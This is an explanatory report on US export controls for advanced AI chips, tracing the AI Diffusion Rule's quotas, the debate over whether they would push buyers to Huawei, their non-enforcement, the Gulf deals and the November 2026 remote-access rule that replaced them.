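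Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, made the case more briefly in January 2025, writing that the rule "threatens to squander America's hard-won technological advantage" and "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security". John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main trade group, warned of "ceding strategic markets to our competitors" in *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025). In April the association told BIS that the controls were so complicated and far-reaching that they would harm the industry's long-term competitiveness, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

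American companies might not have sold fewer chips, at least at first. Anthropic told BIS in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that demand for advanced chips would probably exceed supply for years. In that case, chips that could not go to a country such as Malaysia would have gone to a place such as Texas instead. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis disagreed in *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a ChinaTalk podcast about the rule. He said that many of the displaced chips would have had nowhere to go, because the West was short of data centers. He also expected demand to fall if Chinese companies could no longer rent so many chips abroad.

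Both shortages were real. After the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, McGuire wrote in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Nvidia could barely keep up with American demand. That supports Anthropic's view for the first year of the quota period. The objection is stronger over a longer period because manufacturers can build more factories and customers who have switched suppliers may not come back.

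### Why defenders expected buyers to stay

Defenders of the rule mainly replied that buyers had no good alternative. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant for the think tank RAND, said on the ChinaTalk podcast that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to fill orders even from Baidu and Tencent at home. He said China had one or perhaps two factories making processors at about 7 nanometers, two or three generations behind the leading manufacturers. It was also years behind in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need.

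Harithas, at CSIS, reached a similar conclusion. The leading Chinese AI chips are the Ascend series from Huawei, which makes telecommunications equipment and phones. He put the speed of the Ascend 910B at 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best Blackwell chips.

Software was a second barrier, because most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to rework them for Huawei's chips. Goodrich doubted that an AI company in Thailand would have the engineers to do that. Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher on the same podcast, had looked through a database of about 700 AI systems and found that only two of the roughly 260 whose hardware was known were trained on Huawei's Ascend chips.

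Buyers who ran short of H100s would also have had American alternatives. They could have rented computing power from approved operators or bought Nvidia's uncapped H20s. Goodrich expected countries that disliked the licensing process to choose H20s, which are good enough for running finished models. Brookings didn't consider this possibility when it argued that a shortage of the best American chips would lead buyers to foreign suppliers. It also ignored the national quotas, so it overstated the shortage.

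For most countries the quota was generous. Goodrich pointed out that the fastest US supercomputer, which models nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has 44,000 GPUs, and that any second-tier country could have built one as large under the quota. Those GPUs are AMD chips with about the same peak speed as an H100, so the comparison also holds in TPP. Using SemiAnalysis data, Harithas counted four second-tier countries with more than 1,000 megawatts of planned AI data center capacity, compared with nine of the 18 allies.

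But the objection would hold even if only a few large buyers switched to Chinese suppliers, and developers in Malaysia and India, who would have run short of chips, are the customers a Chinese chipmaker would most want. Harithas also thought that defenders misjudged how governments would react to the limits. He wrote that telling a country "you were never going to win anyway" is very different from telling it "you are not allowed to try".

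### Chips as leverage

Some defenders saw the lack of alternatives as an opportunity. Heim's RAND paper, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), describes computing power as a "strategic leverage point" for shaping how AI spreads globally. Winter-Levy likewise wrote that the rule would formalize the use of AI exports to win geopolitical and technological concessions.

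In return for concessions, governments could get larger quotas and companies could be approved as data center operators. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* said the approval program gave second-tier companies a reason to leave the Chinese technology ecosystem. Harithas wrote that applicants would have to "declare for Washington and eject Beijing".

He also explained how the pressure would work on a company. A developer in Malaysia borrows heavily to build a data center designed for the newest Nvidia chips. If approval takes too long, its loan payments come due while the building stands empty. Installing older chips would waste the expensive cooling and power equipment it has already paid for, so it leases the building to an American cloud company that already has universal approval. The cloud company's customers then move their data there, train their staff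 and build their applications around its services. After a few years, switching to Huawei would cost them too much.

Heim called this arrangement "weaponized interdependence" and compared it to the international banking system, which countries can use freely but can also be cut off from.

Anthropic wanted the government to use this leverage more firmly. It proposed requiring countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the United States before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. They would have to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and Chinese remote access, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. Anthropic also asked BIS to lower the annual allowance of 1,700 H100s for small orders. Like Nvidia, Anthropic had a commercial interest, since it competes with Chinese developers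 and needs large amounts of computing power while chips are scarce.

Anthropic argued for keeping AI data centers in the United States, warning that the country could lose its lead in them as it had in solar panels and lithium-ion batteries. American companies were the first to develop and sell both products, but Chinese companies now control more than 90 percent of the solar panel industry and 80 percent of battery production capacity. Chinese solar manufacturers cut their costs partly by producing huge quantities for export, so the example also supports Nvidia and its allies, who feared Chinese chipmakers would catch up the same way.

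Using chips as leverage conflicts with selling as many as possible. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) described the rule as an attempt to balance controlling technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage for deals between countries. A threat to withhold chips works only if buyers can't easily replace them, and each threat from Washington gives them more reason to look for a replacement. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) argued that the country that leads in deploying computing power worldwide will have critical leverage over the rules for its use. By that reasoning, the United States gains influence by exporting more.

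Harithas thought the arrangement would hold only while complying cost buyers less than switching, the alternatives remained too inefficient, and China's AI industry developed no faster than Washington expected.

### How good Huawei's chips are

The table gives a rough comparison using BIS's measure, peak TPP, calculated from each chip's published speed. Anthropic published the speed for the 910C, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* gives the speeds for the others.

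| Chip | Release | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,500 | 0.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR and 950DT | 2026 | 8,000 | 0.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | planned for early 2027 | 16,000 | 1 |
| Huawei Ascend 960PR | planned for late 2027 | 32,000 | 2 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 60,000 | 3.8 |
| Nvidia R200 | late 2026 | at least 140,000 | about 9 |

Huawei's 2026 chips score lower than the 910C. McGuire suggested that Chinese factories may be struggling to make the stronger design, and that TSMC may have made most of the silicon in the 910C. TSMC produced nearly three million pieces of Ascend silicon for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in violation of US controls.

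Huawei's chips probably compare less well with Nvidia's in practice than their peak speeds suggest. Researchers at DeepSeek found that the 910C performed only 60 percent as well as an H100, although its TPP is about 80 percent as high. Anthropic calculated that the 910C also does half as many operations per watt as Nvidia's GB200. That is a serious drawback in Singapore, where electricity for data centers is scarce, but a smaller one in the Gulf states, which have huge energy reserves.

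For running models, though, TPP makes Huawei's chips look worse than they are, because it doesn't measure memory. The 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory and can read it at 4 terabytes a second, close to the H200's 141 gigabytes and 4.8 terabytes a second. Tom's Hardware also exaggerated one of the gaps by giving the H200 twice the 8-bit speed of the planned 960DT. Its figure for the H200 assumes sparsity, the shortcut that BIS leaves out. Without sparsity, the two chips have about the same 8-bit speed, though Nvidia released the H200 more than three years before the 960DT is due.

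McGuire predicted that Nvidia's best chip would go from five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025 to 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei has since moved up the release of its 960DT chip by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, according to a Reuters story carried by Boursorama, *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. If Huawei keeps to that schedule, the gap should be smaller than McGuire expected.

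### How many chips Huawei can make

Estimates of output vary widely. All the 2025 figures in the table come from McGuire, and the 2026 target comes from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, for all of China | 200,000 | – | – |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000 to 400,000 | – | – |
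| SemiAnalysis | 200,000 to 300,000 | – | – |
| Huawei's reported target, 950PR only | – | about 750,000 | – |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |

In early 2025, Harithas had cited a much higher SemiAnalysis projection of 1.8 million Ascend chips by the end of that year. He considered even that small next to the 14.3 million AI chips that SemiAnalysis expected American companies to deploy in the United States. SemiAnalysis later thought that Huawei had enough silicon for up to 1.5 million units in 2025 but was short of high-bandwidth memory, which the United States had restricted in December 2024.

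An output of 200,000 to 400,000 Ascend 910Cs would match the total processing performance (TPP) of about 160,000 to 320,000 H100s, or three to six national quotas. Huawei's 2026 target of 750,000 950PRs is equivalent to about 380,000 H100s. Sending all of those 950PRs to Malaysia would not have filled the AI data centers planned there, which had room for more than 500,000 H100s.

In McGuire's high case, Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 percent as much in 2027. In his median case, it would produce 1 percent as much in 2027. These percentages depend on his forecasts for both companies, but he calculated that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

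McGuire was arguing for keeping export controls on China, but Huawei's executives, who have the opposite interest, also described a severe shortage in 2026. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said in September that "we do not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China", and that Huawei therefore had no plan for a full international expansion. Two weeks later, Richard Yu, who runs its consumer business, said that China's capacity for advanced chips was very limited and that Huawei's phones and Ascend chips had to share it, according to The Business Times' *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design*.

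Prices support what they said. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, according to a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data center in Inner Mongolia. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), that is more than one and a half times one country's quota.

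Huawei was growing quickly anyway. It expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. By May 2026, Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to zero, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang. So Huawei got the revenue and scale that critics of the quotas had worried about, but from customers in China. Extra orders from India or Brazil would have added little to its output while its factories were full, though they might have let it charge more and borrow more easily to expand.

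SMIC, which makes the 950PR, aims to increase its most advanced production fivefold within two years, and Huawei is adding two factories of its own. Whether they succeed depends largely on separate US and allied controls on chipmaking equipment. Goodrich said of these controls, "If those don't work, none of this policy works." Heim thought the most likely way for the quotas to fail was for officials to assume that because China could not fill the gap in 2025, it never would.

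### What Huawei has sold abroad

In January 2025, Goodrich said that nobody had been able to find a large data center outside China, meaning one with the equivalent of 10,000 to 20,000 H100s, that was filled with Chinese-made AI chips. Almost a year later, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a data center abroad with a large cluster of AI chips, whether or not the chips were Chinese-made.

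Huawei showed more interest in foreign customers in 2026. In June, the head of its cloud business in Latin America said it was considering deploying Ascend chips there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). The Straits Times also mentioned Malaysia and Egypt as markets Huawei was exploring. Xu said in September that Huawei supplied some countries where demand was especially strong, but only in limited volumes.

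On 30 November 2026, Huawei began renting out clusters of Ascend 950 chips to customers outside China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). This is the strongest evidence so far that Huawei is willing to compete abroad while its home market is short of chips. It doesn't show that Huawei can compete on a large scale, since it could open the service with a small number of chips. But renting makes it easier for foreign companies to try the chips without first buying a data center full of them.

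Huawei would not need many chips to supply a prominent project abroad. A cluster equal to 10,000 H100s would take about 20,000 Ascend 950s, less than 3 percent of the 2026 production target. In 2025, Goodrich suggested that Beijing could have Chinese companies use more American H20s at home and send the Chinese chips this freed up to a few prominent projects abroad, as proof that the US rule was failing. McGuire similarly warned that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, Chinese companies could build data centers around the world that competed with American ones for the first time.

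The software barrier has also fallen. DeepSeek designed its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run well on Ascend chips, and Huawei's engineers reportedly worked with it before the release. A company in Egypt that only wants to run V4 would have much less software to rewrite than the Thai company in Goodrich's example. Training is harder to move to Ascend chips. In September 2026, the leading Chinese developers still largely trained on Nvidia chips, although Xu expected many of them to start training on the 950DT in 2027.

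The production figures are better evidence of the quotas' likely effect than the sales figures. Huawei's factories could not meet Chinese demand in 2026, and US quotas on countries such as Brazil would not have increased their output. At most, Beijing could have told Huawei to supply foreign buyers first. The low foreign sales are harder to interpret because no quota limited how many Nvidia chips second-tier countries could buy, so buyers there had little reason to accept a weaker chip and unfamiliar software.

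### Planning for the next restriction

A second version of the objection is that a government may look for other suppliers because it no longer trusts the United States to keep selling, even if it has plenty of chips now. This version does not depend on Huawei's output. Poland worried about whether US sales would continue even though it expected to use only a small part of its quota in 2025.

Harithas worried more that countries would develop their own chips than that they would suddenly switch to Huawei. He expected second-tier countries to use their quotas first, with governments rather than companies deciding who got the chips. Richer countries would then invest in a "third way", developing chips good enough for ordinary business and industrial use. These might be chips designed for a narrow range of tasks, or chips based on RISC-V, an open standard that anyone can use to design processors.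 He admitted that most work on RISC-V chips for AI was still at an early stage. He cited China's drive for self-sufficiency after the United States sanctioned Huawei in 2019 as a precedent.

That comparison has limits. China has a huge home market and had spent many years building a chip industry, but still could not make enough AI chips in 2026. Brazil or the United Arab Emirates would have started much further behind. Any advanced chips they designed would also have come under the foreign direct product rule, whoever made them.

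Open models were an easier way to reduce dependence. Harithas noted that the rule's exemption for published weights gave second-tier developers a reason to publish their models. He cautioned that a cloud provider might refuse to rent out computing power for a very large training run, because the developer could not prove in advance that it would publish the result. He thought companies were more likely to build on efficient open models from China. They could do this on Nvidia chips, and the United States would then keep the chip sale but lose some of its influence over the software.

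The largest buyers on record in 2025 moved closer to American suppliers. Poland lobbied for a place in the first tier, and the EU promised to buy American AI chips. Under one of the Gulf agreements, the United States planned to sell the United Arab Emirates 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. That is 2.7 times the quota for one country, and the chips have as much computing power as half of Huawei's 2025 output.

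None of this refutes the second objection, because the EU made its promise after Washington announced in May 2025 that it would drop the quotas, and the UAE was being offered more chips than the rule would have allowed it on ordinary licenses. Huawei's interest in Malaysia, Egypt and Latin America in 2026 doesn't prove the objection right either, because companies in second-tier countries were dealing with both US and Chinese companies before the rule existed. For example, Nvidia's Malaysian partner YTL also had an agreement with the Chinese operator GDS for the data center next door.

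Whether quotas would have driven buyers to Chinese suppliers was never really tested, because no country used up its quota, was refused more chips and then had to choose between waiting, renting from an American company and buying from Huawei.

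## Why the quotas were never enforced

The Biden administration gave exporters 120 days to comply with the quotas, and Donald Trump took office five days into that period. This left his administration to decide whether to apply them. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted early on that the new administration could carry out the rule as written or change it first, and expected companies to complain directly to Trump's officials.

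Nvidia and Oracle opposed the whole AI Diffusion Rule, Microsoft wanted to keep its security standards but drop the numerical limits, and Anthropic asked for a stricter version. Poland and other governments also lobbied over the rule. On 7 May, Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) reported that the administration was about to drop the rule and had no replacement ready. Axios counted the administration among the rule's main opponents, along with the AI and chip companies, so the companies may not have had to do much persuading.

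### The decision of May 2025

BIS announced its decision on 13 May in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It wrote that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. He called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to share American technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries.

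The protests from Poland, the Baltic states and the European Commission support the diplomatic reason. The claim about innovation is harder to check because BIS gave no estimate of what the rule would have cost.

On the same day, BIS issued three pieces of guidance: on the risks of using Chinese AI chips, on the use of American chips for Chinese AI models, and on how companies could keep their goods from being diverted. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), Commerce said that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. The press release on BIS's website is milder, referring to "the risks of using" such chips. With either wording, BIS was discouraging foreign buyers from turning to Huawei just as it removed the limits that critics said would make them do so.

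### In effect but not enforced

BIS had to publish a new rule to repeal the quotas, because a press release cannot repeal a US regulation. It said it would publish one but gave no date. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out that the export regulations remained unchanged until it did. The quotas stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the formal repeal in November 2026.

Commerce "announced" a rescission in the web version of its press release but "initiated" one in the PDF. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether Commerce should have submitted the decision to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to both houses and to GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress can then use a special procedure to reject it.

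GAO replied on 12 May 2026 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It agreed with Commerce that the planned repeal was not yet a final decision, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to complete it. But GAO found that the order not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted, because the order was final, applied to every exporter and suspended obligations still in the regulations.

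Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO had accepted a similar argument before, when the Education Department went a year without penalizing student loan borrowers who missed payments. But those payments remained due and interest kept accruing, whereas Commerce was acting as if the chip rule no longer existed. Commerce had also told GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which undermined its claim that the decision was an internal matter.

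By GAO's reasoning, the order not to enforce the rule had never legally taken effect. This changed little in practice because GAO cannot make an agency submit a rule or enforce one, and Trump could have vetoed any resolution Congress passed to reject the order.

The decision not to enforce the rule still left exporters with some legal risk. Suppose an American supplier shipped 5,000 H100s to a Brazilian bank in September 2025 without the license that the text of the regulations required. The government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so a later administration could in theory act until September 2030. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) thought companies could argue that they had relied on the press release, but it still advised them to check their transactions against the rule. It also mentioned General Prohibition 10, which bars anyone from dealing in goods they know were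 exported illegally. Read strictly, this could have affected a company that later repaired or resold the bank's servers.

### Which licenses exporters still needed

For most buyers, the decision restored the licensing system of 2023. Exporters again needed licenses only for sales to about 40 countries, by Legal 500's count, and to Chinese-owned and other embargoed buyers anywhere. In a July 2026 Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS described these countries as those in its groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in the favored groups A:5 or A:6. Ordinary buyers in Poland, India, Brazil and Malaysia could again order any number of chips without a license.

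For a year after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters were unsure whether they still needed a license to sell the strongest chips to Chinese-owned buyers outside China, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. That requirement dated from November 2023, but the rule had moved it into the same paragraph as the new worldwide license requirement. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traced the confusion to the May 2025 announcement.

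BIS said on 31 May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, that sellers still needed a license. It added that genuine data center operators did not have to stop using chips because of the guidance. BIS may therefore have suspected that some Chinese-owned operators had already installed chips bought without a license.

Leaving the rule unrepealed created doubt about another control that the Trump administration wanted to keep, the worldwide license requirement for exports from chip factories. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, warned in a letter on the committee's website that companies could read the rule in a "highly damaging" way. He urged BIS to issue similar guidance for factories or to repeal the rule formally and restate the requirement.

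China, which had faced near-total denial in the third tier, got easier terms in January 2026. BIS stopped presuming denial for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and began to judge applications case by case, according to Mondaq (2026). The computing power exported had to stay below half of what the seller shipped to US customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on them. Officials also considered a limit of 75,000 H200s per Chinese company, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). That is one and a half times the quota the Biden administration had set for all of Portugal. Legis1 reported that shipments had begun by July.

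### Agreements with the Gulf states

In practice, agreements with individual governments replaced the quotas. The US framework agreement with the United Arab Emirates dates from 15 May 2025, the day exporters would have had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule. It includes a 1-gigawatt AI data center in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

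Ordinary licenses under the quota could not have supplied enough chips for a site of that size. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, 1 gigawatt can power about 500,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, 38 times the quota for one country. A single operator with one-country approval could have installed only about 85,000 GB300s by 2027, so filling the site would have taken six such operators. The rule would have made this project much harder, though BIS did not mention the Gulf among its reasons for dropping it.

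The first large approvals were smaller. In November 2025, Commerce authorized exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to two companies, one in Saudi Arabia and one in the UAE, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). That wording doesn't make clear whether each company could buy 35,000 or the two had to share them. If the chips were GB300s, 35,000 per company would have put each country above even a doubled quota, while an equal split would have given each about 1.3 times its quota.

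An approved operator could also have installed 35,000 GB300s under the AI Diffusion Rule, from the spring of 2026. The demands on the buyer's country changed more. The Biden administration had wanted assurances about technology security in return for a larger quota, but no money. The licenses that let Nvidia and the American chipmaker Cerebras supply the UAE required the country to invest one dollar in US AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

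The UAE also agreed to remove Huawei equipment and pledged about $1.4 trillion over ten years for American energy and AI projects, according to Fudan University. In its July 2026 rule, BIS valued the UAE's direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. That would put the UAE ahead of Japan, long the largest foreign investor in the country, so the figure probably includes money pledged but not yet invested.

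Less is public about the Saudi terms. The Commerce Department said Saudi Arabia had also agreed to invest in the United States. The Saudi government had to give Washington formal assurances before buying advanced chips, according to a document seen by Alper and Nellis of Reuters.

In July 2026, BIS went further for the UAE and let approved buyers there receive advanced chips without a license. These buyers include the Emirati government, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other buyers in the UAE still needed licenses.

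BIS's new permission for G42 and Core42 did not limit the number of chips. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, G42 could have sought one-country approval, which would have capped it at 320,000 H100 equivalents in 2027. The new permission was to expire after 270 days, on 6 April 2027, and both companies would have to apply again unless they became "U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis pointed out that BIS did not define that term.

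Morgan Lewis expected the UAE rule to be a template for other Gulf states and strategic partners. Negotiating with each country lets Washington fit the terms to the buyer, which a uniform quota could not do, but it is a lot of work for a small agency like BIS. Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) reported in April that licensing delays, staff departures and a lack of policy direction at BIS threatened Trump's goal of selling more chips abroad.

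### The draft of March 2026

In July 2025, the administration had not decided whether to write the promised replacement, and officials in the White House and the Commerce Department were still debating the broader strategy, Semafor reported. On 26 February 2026, Commerce sent a draft to the White House office that reviews regulations. The government's regulatory agenda had described it as a "more streamlined framework" that would also repeal parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

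A week later, Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that officials were considering requiring companies to get US permission for virtually all AI chip exports, to any country. The conditions would have depended on the size of the purchase, measured in GB300s.

The review would have been fairly simple for up to 1,000 chips. Alper and Nellis reported that a buyer could avoid the license if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that kept the chips from being linked into a larger cluster. This could have closed a gap in the Biden rule's exception for small orders, which relied on buyers to count their own chips honestly. It would have worked only if buyers could not disable the software.

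Buyers of more than 1,000 chips would have needed clearance before applying for a license, and might have had to disclose their business models or accept visits from US officials. If one company owned more than 200,000 chips in one country, that country's government would have had to make strict security commitments and match the purchase with investment in American AI, according to Capital Brief's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The summary gave no ratio for the investment. Reuters described the condition as investment or security guarantees, and reported that governments would also have had to give assurances for purchases of up to 100,000 chips.

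The table compares the draft with what a Polish company would have faced under the AI Diffusion Rule. The chip counts are examples, converted at about 59,900 TPP per GB300.

| GB300s ordered | March 2026 draft | AI Diffusion Rule, Polish company |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | Simple review or exemption | No license, as a small order |
| 5,000 | Clearance, then a license | License, using 38% of Poland's quota |
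| 50,000 | The same, and possibly government assurances | Only as an approved data center operator |
| 250,000 | Security commitments and investment in the United States | Above even an approved operator's limit |

The draft had no fixed ceiling, so a Polish company with a very large project would have had a better chance of getting its chips than under the quotas. The 200,000-chip step alone equals about 15 national quotas. A Dutch company would have been worse off for orders of every size, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let it order any of these amounts without a license. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* concluded that the draft placed greater burdens on longtime allies and gave them a reason to look for other suppliers. Fudan University gave the example of Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with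 computing power from 200,000 GB300s and would have faced American scrutiny at each of its European sites.

Tom's Hardware also calculated that an investment requirement like the UAE's would double the price of chips for foreign buyers. That overstates the cost, because a country that invests in an American data center owns a share of it and can earn a return. But the country would still have had to raise twice as much money at the start, which is much easier for the UAE than for Poland.

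Saif Khan, a former Biden national security official now at the think tank Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the draft could help against smuggling and make the largest AI sites more secure. But he thought a worldwide license requirement was too broad, and that the administration might be using it as leverage over allies rather than for security. The reported investment condition supports his suspicion, since a buyer's investment in Texas doesn't keep its chips from being smuggled. The draft that Reuters saw left out model weights, which the Biden administration had treated as a security risk.

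### Why Commerce withdrew it

Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after submitting it. The notice on the White House budget office's website gave no reason, according to Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

The best evidence suggests that the draft was withdrawn because the White House opposed it. On 5 March, a senior White House official said the draft did not reflect Trump's statements on export controls or his policy of encouraging AI exports, according to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026). Commerce wrote the same day that it would not return to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It wanted to formalize the approach it had used in the Gulf. A former official told Freifeld of Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views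 within the administration.

Tom's Hardware later said the quotas were never enforced because the American AI industry pushed back. The two explanations are compatible, since the White House and the chip companies both wanted more chips sold abroad.

After the withdrawal, a US official said that the text "was always a draft" and that discussions had been preliminary. This understated how far the text had gotten, because Commerce had submitted it for review as a final rule. But the version under review may have differed from the document reporters saw.

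Three days later, another part of the Commerce Department opened the next stage of a program to promote AI exports. It invited groups of American companies to propose packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. The groups had 90 days from 1 April to submit proposals. Fudan University interpreted this as a shift from reviewing every project to working through a selected group of American suppliers.

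According to Morgan Lewis, Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule and would focus on new rulemaking instead. The remote-access rule that The Information reported in August was narrower. According to Tom's Hardware, it would target Chinese companies' use of AI chips in countries such as Thailand and Singapore, and Commerce might show it to trade groups as early as September. The department's authority to impose it was still in question.

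## The rule that replaced the quotas in November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) repealed the quotas. BIS published the rule on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. Like the AI Diffusion Rule, it is an interim final rule. BIS dated its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), Sunday, 15 November. Most law firms date the release to the 16th, when BIS filed the text for public inspection.

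BIS said in the press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale took this as a sign that the government had been divided over whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The rule came days after Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigned amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to the cloud provider Megaspeed, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA. The scandal may have affected the rule's timing, but The Information had already reported on the plan in August.

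TechCrunch also reported that the government wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign companies. It has not been confirmed that the government did so.

The new rule covers the same chips as the quotas did. In it, BIS writes "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" because a presidential order replaced the term.

### What BIS deleted and what it kept

BIS deleted the worldwide license requirement and, with it, the national quotas. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also removed the exceptions for allies and small orders, the approval program for data center operators, and the control on model weights. It gave up its claim over weights that foreign developers produce with controlled chips.

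The new rule kept two parts of the old system. Companies can still use the supply-chain exception to move chips between countries during manufacturing, and the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide. Keeping it worldwide settled the doubt that John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, had raised about exports from chip factories.

For most destinations, BIS went back to the license requirements of 2023. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Vietnam among the countries covered, as well as China and Russia, but not the Netherlands, Poland or India. Dutch and Polish buyers are therefore treated alike again, and the EU is no longer divided into tiers, either in the regulations or in practice.

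### Data centers with Chinese customers

The main new control depends on who uses the chips in a data center. A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that gives, or will give, companies from the old third tier access to more than 12 million TPP in total. A company counts as third-tier if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100s or 200 of its GB300s, which would fill almost three racks.

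The rule depends on the customers' home country, and the data center can be in any foreign country. The summary of Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), a CyberScoop article, instead refers to data centers "in arms-embargoed nations".

If an Indian company has 20,000 H100s in Mumbai and rents 400 of them to each of two Chinese companies, each customer has access to about 6.3 million TPP. But BIS adds the two together, and the total of 12.7 million is over the threshold. The supplier of the Indian company's next shipment would then need a license, apparently even if all the new chips were for Indian customers, because the test is what the data center as a whole provides.

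Splitting the customers between two buildings would not necessarily keep each one under the threshold, because BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers". These are separate sites that share resources and workloads over a network as if they were one, even if their only link is digital. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advised companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers without putting any of them over the threshold. It would have trouble training one large model that way, but could easily run a finished model for different groups of users.

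According to the law firms, the threshold does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a day puts a data center over the threshold, but one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though it gets more than 250 times as much computing done.

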